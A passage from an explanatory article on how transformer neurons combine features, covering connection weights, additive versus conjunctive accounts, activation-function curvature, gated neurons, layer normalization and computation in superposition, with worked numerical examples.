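# Feature composition across neurons in transformer language models

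## How earlier features reach a later neuron, and the two accounts of what happens there

Feature composition is how several properties of a text, detected by earlier parts of a neural network, jointly determine what a later part computes. Researchers study it mainly in transformer language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Much of this research looks at single neurons, because a neuron combines earlier results. For example, one neuron may receive a signal that a word names a weapon and another that it names a kitchen tool. Its output depends on both signals, and the open question is whether their effects simply add up or whether the two together have an additional effect.

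### From text to neurons

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, such as "manager" or "manag". For each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that this vector starts as an embedding of the token (a vector the model learned for it in training) plus an embedding of its position. Each later component reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. A component cannot erase what is already there, but it can add its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities.

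Attention heads alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head reads the streams of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the current stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons side by side. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that several studies of this subject use, has 6,400 neurons in each MLP layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336.

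The arithmetic of one neuron is short. The neuron multiplies each number in the stream by an input weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. This total is the pre-activation. A nonlinear function then turns it into the neuron's activation; the one in GPT-2 leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Finally the neuron multiplies a second vector, its output weights, by the activation and adds the product to the stream. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the whole layer, with biases left out, as

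MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here h is the stream vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i, and σ is the nonlinear function. When researchers say that a neuron "fires", "reads" or "writes", they mean these multiplications and additions.

Llama and most other recent models have gated neurons, which have three weight vectors instead of two (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. The simpler two-vector description still holds approximately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active gated neuron is selective for roughly one input direction when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

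### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the activation values. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe two features present with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂ as producing the vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. They admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

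A model often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not quite perpendicular cause interference, where one active feature makes another appear weakly active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them often outweighs the interference. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

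One consequence for neurons is polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions an early count averaging 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Polysemanticity is distinct from superposition, because a network with two features and two neurons could mix both features into each neuron without any superposition.

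Researchers often separate the mixture by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that approximates a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, also with few features active at a time. Both approximations leave some error.

### One signal from neuron to neuron

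Suppose the current token is "knife" and a neuron in an early layer, the upstream neuron, responds to weapons and fires with an activation of 2. For simplicity, suppose also that the residual stream has only three dimensions. If the neuron's output weights are (2, −1, −1), it adds 2 × (2, −1, −1) = (4, −2, −2) to the stream. Other neurons and attention heads add their own vectors.

Before a later MLP layer reads the stream, layer normalization makes a rescaled copy of it. It subtracts the average of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor, the gain, and adds a learned constant. The downstream neuron then applies its input weights to the copy. Suppose the gains are (1, 0.5, 2) and the downstream input weights are (1, 1, −0.5). Multiplying both by (2, −1, −1) position by position and adding the products gives 2·1·1 + (−1)·0.5·1 + (−1)·2·(−0.5) =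 2.5.

That number is the connection weight between the two neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, released lists of the most strongly connected neurons in GPT-2 XL, both positive and negative. The README for their data, of which the software index Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy, gives the definition. With v for the upstream neuron's output weights, g for the gain of the layer normalization in front of the downstream MLP layer, and w for the downstream neuron's input weights, it is

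connection weight = v · diag(g) · w = Σₖ vₖ gₖ wₖ

The sum runs over the dimensions of the residual stream, and the upstream neuron may sit in any earlier layer.

The formula includes the gain but not the division by the spread, because the spread changes from token to token. If the spread is 2.5 in the example, the weapons neuron adds 2 × 2.5 / 2.5 = 2 to the downstream pre-activation; if it is 5, the same activation adds only 1. The formula also omits the subtraction of the average, which generally adds a small correction but makes no difference here because the output weights in the example average zero. On any one token, every upstream neuron shares the same divisor, so their relative contributions are unaffected. But the divisor depends on everything in the stream, so a second active feature can change how much the first one contributes.

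The formula also covers only the direct route, but a signal can also pass through attention heads or other neurons. The token's own embedding is in the stream from the start, so Bills and colleagues define a separate weight from token to neuron, with the embedding in place of v. A downstream neuron might respond to "knife" mostly through the embedding, with the weapons neuron contributing little.

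Even on the direct route, a large weight may not matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits series, researchers trained a one-layer transformer and wrote out every direct weight between its tokens, learned features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight exists because too many connections share a narrow stream. Both useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and removing the least effective 70% barely worsened the model's predictions. This model has no layer normalization, and the weights studied connect features and tokens rather than pairs of neurons. But neurons in GPT-2 XL also communicate through a shared stream, so strong connections between them are best treated as candidates for the ones that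 matter.

*How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of these connection weights "categorical attention". A neuron with a large weight from an upstream neuron takes up more of what that neuron responds to. These weights are fixed once training ends, unlike those in attention heads, which compute new mixing weights for every text and apply them across positions. Categorical attention is also different from additive attention, an older mechanism from machine translation that scores how well two vectors match by transforming them, adding the results and passing the sum through a small network. Below, attention to features always means connection weights.

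### Is a neuron the right thing to study?

Even if features are directions and neurons respond to several things, the architecture provides a first reason to study neurons one at a time. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give an identical model. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form a special set of axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

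The experimental case has become much stronger recently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and handle harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced every other MLP neuron's activation with its average (mean ablation), then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 100 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 matched the full model almost perfectly. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller.

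Earlier comparisons favored SAE features over neurons, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices of method. Previous work used the output of the MLP layer, after the neurons have written to the residual stream and the privileged axes are gone, and this made the circuits about 100 times larger. It also estimated influence with a noisier method, under which SAE features still perform modestly better. The parity between neurons and SAE features therefore depends partly on method, and this grammar task is narrow.

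They also traced how the model answers a question that takes two steps, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand, in groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". On most of 50 similar questions, scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's answer from the capital to the state. Evidently, a single neuron can at least sometimes carry an interpretable step.

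*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for small groups of neurons that recur together across ten million prompts in the same Llama model. One group of six makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Keeping those six, plus four neurons that are active almost everywhere, and silencing the remaining 86,000 or so in the same layers left most predictions after "an" nearly intact. Across held-out prompts, though, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of even one layer only 10.3% of the time, against 3% for a random baseline. The search could have missed groups, so the true figure may be higher, but the result suggests that examples as clear as the "an" group are not typical of what this method finds.

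The six neurons also show how studying neurons one at a time can mislead. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the others compensate, so a researcher who tested each neuron this way would conclude that none of them matters.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied learned features in 13 published transcoders and found many whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features often made up more than half of all feature activations. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but not over their wider activation range. They also almost never singled out specific two-word phrases, which transcoder features did in 75.6% of the cases tested. The matches were much rarer in early layers. This is a problem for conclusions drawn from a model's first layers, where Pichat and colleagues took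 their GPT-2 XL data, although the transcoder results come from newer models with gated neurons.

Convenient names for neurons, such as "the weapons neuron", need the same caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident descriptions GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and it found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles described.

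An intermediate approach builds features out of neurons. Shafran and colleagues record an MLP layer's activations over many tokens and factor the table of activations into two smaller tables. The first lists features, each a weighted combination of a limited set of neurons that tend to fire together. The second gives the strength of each feature on each token as a non-negative number. Because the features are made of existing neurons, researchers can see which neurons they share.

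For example, the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each also has some of its own. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified one set of neurons at a time. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Monday raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other six days. For every day, amplifying the exclusive neurons raised the logit of that day's own name, though Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly.

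Shafran and colleagues conclude that the model composes groups of neurons additively. The intervention results support shared parts, but they are weaker evidence for addition, because the method can only describe activations as sums and the experiment amplified the core and the exclusive neurons separately. Testing for addition would require amplifying both together and comparing the effect with the two separate effects.

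### Two accounts of "knife"

An example from Pichat and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. Two upstream neurons feed the same downstream neuron through positive connection weights. One responds most to weapons ("knife", "gun", "bomb", "grenade") and the other to kitchen utensils ("knife", "spatula", "colander", "mixer"), so "knife" strongly activates both.

On the additive account, the downstream neuron responds to "knife" because two upstream features together give it more input than one would. Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by its connection weight, whatever else is active, so the number of active features matters only through its effect on the total. Suppose the weapons neuron and the kitchen neuron each add 1 to the pre-activation for "knife", for a total of 2. If the weapons neuron adds 2 for "grenade" and the kitchen neuron adds nothing, the downstream neuron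 should respond equally to both words, other inputs being the same.

On the conjunctive account, the two features together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. The downstream neuron might respond weakly to "grenade" and to "spatula" but strongly to "knife", and so represent something like household blades, which neither upstream neuron represents. The natural measure is the interaction contrast, which is the output with both features, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. If the outputs are 3 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, the contrast is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, whereas purely additive effects would give 0. A threshold in the neuron's nonlinear function can produce a positive contrast from an ordinary weighted sum, so a positive contrast does not prove that the neuron has a special mechanism for combining features.

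Pichat and colleagues call the stronger response to a token like "knife" categorical phasing and compare it to an echo or a resonance, which suggests the conjunctive account. But they derive it from the weighted sum. A token that is highly active in several upstream neurons adds several large terms, so the total is high. This is the additive account, unless their token statistics from GPT-2 XL show that the number of categories has an effect when the total input is held constant.

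## What the arithmetic of one neuron allows

The formula for a neuron settles part of the question before any experiment. Take one downstream neuron on one token, follow only the direct route, and treat the divisor in layer normalization as fixed for now. With two upstream features A and B, the pre-activation is

z = s + a·x_A + b·x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the strengths of the features (1 for present and 0 for absent, in the simplest case), and a and b are the amounts they add at strength 1. The starting input s is the bias plus everything else that reaches the neuron. Feature A adds the same amount to z whether or not B is present, whatever the weights. Any joint effect on the neuron's output must therefore come from the activation function, a gate (which most newer models have) or layer normalization, whose divisor actually varies with the input.

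Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, proved a more general version for simple feedforward networks. If two inputs interact, both must reach at least one common hidden unit. Paths that meet only in the final weighted sum create no interaction. Conversely, two inputs that reach the same hidden unit usually interact there. Since nearly all weights in a trained network differ from zero, almost every pair of features interacts at least a little, so it is more useful to measure how strongly two features interact than to check whether they do.

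### Measuring a joint effect

With f(x_A, x_B) for whatever output is of interest, the interaction contrast from the "knife" example is

C = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The difference f(1,1) − f(0,1) is the effect of A when B is present, and f(1,0) − f(0,0) is its effect when B is absent. C is the first difference minus the second, so it measures how much B changes the effect of A and, by symmetry, how much A changes the effect of B. For the pre-activation, C = (s + a + b) − (s + a) − (s + b) + s = 0 for all s, a and b.

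*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes the same quantity in a real model, GPT-2 Small. It takes the full input to a layer's activation functions on a real token and makes three altered versions by subtracting one component's contribution, another's, or both. It then passes the original and the altered versions through the activation function. The components are pieces of a factored weight matrix rather than features, but the arithmetic is identical. Here "neither" means that the two contributions are removed and the rest of that token's input stays. The remaining input differs from token to token, so the same pair can have a large contrast on one token and none on another.

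Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, define a related measure for features that vary continuously. They begin with integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much of the output's change is due to each input. This gives A's share of the output. Applying the method again to A's share gives the part that depends on B, which is the second-order attribution of the pair. If the function is additive, meaning f(x_A, x_B) = f₁(x_A) + f₂(x_B), A's share doesn't depend on B and the second-order attribution is zero.

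Both measures are zero for additive functions, but they can differ in size when features interact. For the function 3·x_A·x_B, with both features going from 0 to 1, the contrast is 3. The second-order attribution is 0.75 for A then B and 0.75 for B then A, and the method splits the remaining 1.5 between A paired with itself and B paired with itself. Numbers from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

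Second-order attribution depends on the mixed second derivative, which is the rate at which the effect of A changes as B grows. For a neuron with a smooth activation function σ, this derivative is a·b·σ″(z), the product of the two contributions and the curvature of the activation function at the neuron's current input. Where the function is linear, the curvature is zero, so the effects of the two features add.

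### AND, OR and addition with a simple threshold

The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose each of the two features adds 1 to the neuron's input.

With a starting input of 0, the pre-activation is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. None of these is negative, so the outputs are also 0, 1, 1 and 2. The contrast is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the neuron is additive.

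With a starting input of −1, the pre-activations are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, giving a contrast of 1. The neuron now computes a logical AND, although its weights for the two features haven't changed. Its behavior varies continuously between these cases. With a starting input of −0.5, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron responds to either feature alone but three times as strongly to both.

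This AND depends on how strong a single feature can get. If A appears alone at strength 2, the pre-activation is −1 + 2 = 1 and the output is 1, exactly as if both features had been present at strength 1. What the neuron really tests is whether the total contribution exceeds 1. With a third feature of the same weight, it would respond to any two of the three, and more strongly to all three. The AND is reliable only if no feature is ever strong enough to cross the threshold alone. (A layer can also compute many different ANDs with comparatively few neurons, which the next section takes up.)

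A logical OR needs the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, which have a contrast of −1. One ReLU neuron cannot produce these outputs from two excitatory features, meaning features that raise its input. The slope of ReLU is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the slope never falls as the input rises. A second feature therefore adds at least as much to the output as it would have added alone, whereas an OR needs it to add nothing. This means the contrast cannot be negative.

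Two neurons can do it together. Let both receive the two features, one with a starting input of 0 and the other with −1, and give them opposite output weights:

ReLU(x_A + x_B) − ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1)

The first neuron produces 0, 1, 1, 2 and the second produces 0, 0, 0, 1, so subtracting the second from the first gives 0, 1, 1, 1. A transformer does this subtraction when both neurons add their outputs to the residual stream.

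The restriction to excitatory features matters because the contrast alone doesn't identify the logical function. If A raises the input by 1 and B lowers it by 1, a neuron that starts at 0 produces 1 with A alone and 0 with B alone, both features or neither. This is "A but not B", and its contrast is −1, the same as for OR. All four outputs are needed to distinguish the two functions.

Early artificial neurons could compute OR. They were binary threshold units (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*), which output 1 whenever the input passes a threshold, however large the input is. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives an OR, and a threshold of 1.5 gives an AND. A ReLU neuron fails to compute OR because its output also depends on how far the input is above the threshold.

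### GELU and the role of curvature

GPT-2 uses the activation function GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who introduced GELU, derive it as the average output of a neuron that passes on its input z with probability Φ(z) and outputs zero otherwise. GELU resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, except that it dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs.

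The table gives the outputs for two features that each add 1. The contrasts come from unrounded values.

| Activation function | Starting input | Neither | One alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GELU | −2 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.27 |
| GELU | −1 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| GELU | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 0.27 |
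| GELU | +1 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 3.00 | −0.07 |

Curvature explains the signs. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative of GELU as

GELU″(z) = φ(z)·(2 − z²)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Since φ is always positive, GELU curves upward when z lies between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and downward outside that range. When each feature adds 1, the contrast equals an average of this curvature between s and s + 2, with the middle of the interval counting most. From −1, the interval runs from −1 to 1 and all of it curves upward, so the contrast is large. From 0, the interval runs to 2 and includes a stretch of downward curvature that cancels some of the rest. From +1, most of the interval curves downward and the contrast is slightly negative.

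The contrast is never more than slightly negative. GELU's slope peaks at about 1.13 and then falls toward 1, so the first feature's presence can only slightly reduce the second's effect. For two features that each add 1 to the neuron's input, the contrast never falls below about −0.08, while an OR would need −1.

A positive contrast doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron detects the combination of two features, as the row for −2 shows. Its contrast of 0.27 is the same as from a starting input of 0, but the neuron's output with both features is zero. The contrast is positive only because each feature alone pushes the output down into GELU's dip, and the two together bring it back up. The contrast can also be close to zero when the neuron isn't additive in general. This happens from a starting input of about 0.6, where the upward and downward curvature cancel almost exactly. Showing that a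 neuron is additive therefore requires testing several starting inputs or several feature strengths.

Weak features can look additive in pairs and still have a considerable joint effect as a group. If each feature adds only 0.1 to an input that starts at 0, each has a separate effect of about 0.054, and the contrast for a pair is only 0.008. A researcher who tested such features in pairs would reasonably call them additive. But ten of them together raise the input to 1 and the output to 0.84, while their separate effects sum to 0.54.

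Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured each neuron's average pre-activation over ordinary text. In four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, the median neuron's average was between about −1.5 and −1.0. This average includes the contributions of any active features, so it isn't exactly the s of the example. Still, it suggests that many neurons in this family of models have starting inputs near the part of GELU where features that add about 1 each would interact most.

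The bias supplies little of this negative input. Much more comes from a component of the residual stream that stays nearly the same across ordinary text, because the neurons' input weights point slightly against it. In GPT-2 Medium, Tuomi found that this component contributes 15 to 18 times as much as the bias. In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, removing it at one layer made activations above 0.5 about nine times as common. Two models in Meta's OPT family were exceptions, because a constant in their layer normalization almost cancels the component. A researcher who reads a neuron's threshold from its bias alone will usually place it much too close to zero, and can therefore predict that a ReLU-like neuron adds its features when it actually computes an AND.

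GELU is nearly straight far from the bend, and both accounts predict much the same thing there. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) compares a trained GELU neuron to a switch that either blocks its input or passes it on. The contrast is near zero if two features leave the neuron's input well below the bend, or if the input was already well above it. A large joint effect appears only on tokens where the features move the input through the curved region, so an average over all tokens can hide it.

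### Gated neurons multiply two sums

Most recent models have a more direct way to combine features. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU, the most common kind of gated neuron. With g for the gate sum, which passes through a function called Swish, and u for the linear sum, the neuron's activation is

Swish(g) · u

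Swish(g) is g multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g. Its curve looks much like GELU's. Both are near zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive.

Suppose feature A adds 1 to the gate sum only, feature B adds 1 to the linear sum only, and both sums start at 0. With A alone the activation is Swish(1)·0 = 0, with B alone it is Swish(0)·1 = 0, and with both it is Swish(1)·1 ≈ 0.73. The neuron therefore computes an AND without a negative starting input. Making A stronger can push a ReLU neuron over its threshold without B, but here A alone produces no activation at any strength because the linear sum is still zero.

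More generally, if the gate sum starts at g₀ and A adds a to it, while B adds b to the linear sum, the contrast is

C = [Swish(g₀ + a) − Swish(g₀)] · b

The contrast is large when A opens a nearly closed gate. When A hardly changes the gate, B has nearly the same effect with or without A.

The linear sum can also be negative, which reverses the sign of the output. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose gate responds both to contexts about negation or polarity and to words such as "until". Its activation was +2.76 on a piece of code full of comparison and minus signs, where the linear sum was positive, and −4.53 on the phrase "it wasn't until 1817". The output weights are the same in both cases, so the neuron adds a vector to the stream in the first context and subtracts it in the second. An ordinary GELU neuron can do this only very weakly,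 since its activation never falls below about −0.17.

The algebra is simplest without the Swish function, which leaves a bilinear neuron with activation g·u. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied models built this way. Earlier language-modelling results that they cite put bilinear layers ahead of ReLU layers and only slightly behind SwiGLU. Let feature A add a₁ to the gate sum and a₂ to the linear sum, and let B add b₁ and b₂. Multiplying out gives the contrast

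C = a₁b₂ + b₁a₂

The contrast doesn't depend on the starting inputs, so it is the same on every token where the features have these strengths. For a GELU neuron, the contrast also depends on everything else the neuron receives.

Multiplying the two sums does not always produce an AND. If A adds (1, 1) and B adds (1, −1), the two cross terms cancel and the features are additive. If A adds (1, 1) and B adds (−1, −1), with both sums starting at 0, the activation is (x_A − x_B)². This is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, which is an exclusive or (XOR), a function that no single ReLU neuron can compute.

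Pearce and colleagues collect these pairwise terms in an interaction matrix, a table that shows how every pair of inputs affects a chosen output. They trained a six-layer bilinear model on simple children's stories and used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after an MLP layer. One output feature makes words like "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation such as "not" or "never". In its interaction matrix, features for negation combine strongly with features that predict negative words, but neither kind has much effect by itself. So if the current token is "not" and the model was about to predict "bad", the layer shifts the prediction toward "good". Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, and the output feature draws on the whole layer rather than on one neuron. The example still shows that a trained language model can learn a conjunction that a researcher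 can find in the weights.

They also explain how the layer achieves the AND. A product is a difference between two squares:

g·u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

If only g is active, both squares equal g² and cancel. If both features are equally active, the second square is zero and the first remains. In the negation example, a sentiment feature alone contributes about equally to a positive and a negative term, while adding the negation feature mainly increases the positive term. An approximation using only these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, and 0.76 when that feature was active.

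Strongly active gated neurons are approximately bilinear, and the same identity explains the two input directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in them. A strong positive activation means that g and u are both large and positive, so the input must align with the sum of the gate weights and the linear weights. A strong negative activation means that the input aligns with their difference instead. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations could therefore describe it well as detecting one direction and miss that its output is a product of two sums.

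*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* finds that the gate weights and linear weights of individual neurons in 12 models are nearly perpendicular in most of them. This doesn't establish that the neurons combine different features, because two perpendicular weight vectors can both detect the same feature. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). A neuron with these two weight vectors would use both to detect a feature in the direction (1, 1).

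This "double checking" makes detection more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would respond positively across the half-plane where the first coordinate is positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it responds positively mainly in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. One neuron in the language model OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both sums indicate that "well" is already a likely next word, as after "Oh". This is mathematically a conjunction, but it doesn't combine two different ideas, whereas the "knife" example combines "weapon" and "kitchen tool". To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to find which features drive each sum.

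### Layer normalization links every feature to every other

So far the divisor in layer normalization has been fixed, but as the standard deviation of the stream it changes with every active feature. (Llama and many other recent models skip subtracting the average, but they still divide by the overall size of the vector.)

For example, suppose that the numbers in the stream have a variance of 12 without either feature, and that feature A raises it by 4 and feature B by 9. The standard deviation is then √16 = 4 with A alone and √25 = 5 with both. Suppose also that A adds 4 to the neuron's weighted sum before dividing by the standard deviation, while B and the rest of the stream add nothing. The pre-activation is 4/4 = 1 with A alone, 4/5 = 0.8 with both, and 0 otherwise. B therefore weakens the effect of A by a fifth, even though its connection weight is zero, and the contrast is −0.2 before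 the activation function is applied.

The direction of the change depends on what else the neuron receives. If most neurons rest at a negative input, as Tuomi found, a larger divisor also shrinks that negative input and can make a neuron easier to activate. When Tuomi gave Phi-2 a text that repeats a single token, the divisor rose to between 8 and 15 times its usual size, and the typical neuron in one late layer had a positive activation on 79% of tokens, up from 9%. Ordinary text doesn't come close to this effect, and even repeating a sequence of four tokens instead of one brought the divisor back to normal.

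In principle, this division can replace activation functions. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, proved that a network of only linear maps and layer normalization can separate any set of labelled points if it has enough layers. Their introductory example is XOR. They rotate the four points (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0) by 45 degrees and keep one coordinate, which puts the first two points at 0 and the others at about +0.71 and −0.71. They then give every point a second coordinate of 0.5 and divide each point by its length. The division makes the second coordinate depend on the first. It becomes 1 for the first pair and about 0.58 for the other, so a single cutoff separates the classes.

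It is unclear how much trained language models use the interactions that layer normalization's changing divisor creates. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced this divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only about 0.03, excluding a few unusual texts on which the modified model was badly overconfident. A model of this kind can therefore perform almost as well without these interactions, but the original model still has them, and other parts may have learned to compensate during fine-tuning.

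The divisor is harder to ignore when measuring feature effects. Researchers commonly "freeze" it, keeping its value from the original run when they calculate a component's contribution. This makes the pre-activation additive by assumption. Baroni and colleagues tested this approximation at the end of GPT-2 Small, where the model converts its final vector into scores. They compared the frozen estimate of each attention head's direct effect on the correct next token with the result of subtracting the head's output. The average error was 49% of the average effect. One neuron usually changes the stream less than a whole attention head does, so the error for a single upstream feature is probably smaller, but an interaction contrast can also be small. The error was zero in the models without layer normalization, so they are useful for repeating any test for interaction.

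### One neuron can fit both accounts

These results mean that the additive and conjunctive accounts can both be right about the same neuron. In the earlier example, the weapons neuron and the kitchen neuron each add 1 to the downstream neuron's input for "knife", while the weapons neuron alone adds 2 for "grenade". If the downstream neuron has a ReLU and a starting input of −1, its output for "knife" is 1, but it would be 0 if only one of the two upstream neurons were active at that strength. The contrast measured at the output is therefore 1, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, as the conjunctive account holds. But the output for "grenade" is also 1, so the output depends on the total input and not on how many features supply it, as the additive account holds.

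The two statements are compatible because they describe different points in the computation. The features add before the activation function and form an AND after it. Whether features combine additively or conjunctively therefore depends on where one measures.

In a stronger version of the conjunctive account, "knife" would produce a higher output than "grenade" from the same total input. A gated neuron can do this. If the two features for "knife" together add 1 to the gate sum and 1 to the other sum, the output is Swish(1)·1 ≈ 0.73, whereas a feature that adds 2 to the gate sum alone gives an output of 0. GPT-2 XL has no gated neurons. It uses GELU neurons, whose output depends only on the pre-activation, however many features contributed to it. So if the number of active categories seems to matter in GPT-2 XL at a fixed total, the total must have left something out, such as a change in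 the divisor or input from neurons that the researchers didn't count.

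## Networks built or trained to combine features

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features, but a layer with a separate neuron for every pair of m features would need m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. A layer needs far fewer if each neuron helps compute the AND of many pairs, which researchers call computation in superposition. In such a layer, a group of neurons can represent the combination of "weapon" and "kitchen tool", though no single neuron does.

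### Recovering every AND from shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Universal-AND, in which a layer must compute the AND of every pair of m features at once. For each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within a small error ε of 1 when both features are present and of 0 otherwise. Each feature is either present or absent, and at most s are present at a time, where s is much smaller than m.

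The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that its output is zero unless at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features.

For a small case, it is easier to choose the subsets by hand than at random. Take eight features, A to H, which form 28 pairs, and 14 neurons connected to these groups:

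ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Every pair of features appears in exactly three groups, and every set of three features appears in exactly one. To read "A and B", average the neurons ABCD, ABEF and ABGH:

| Active features | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
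| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A, C, E, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

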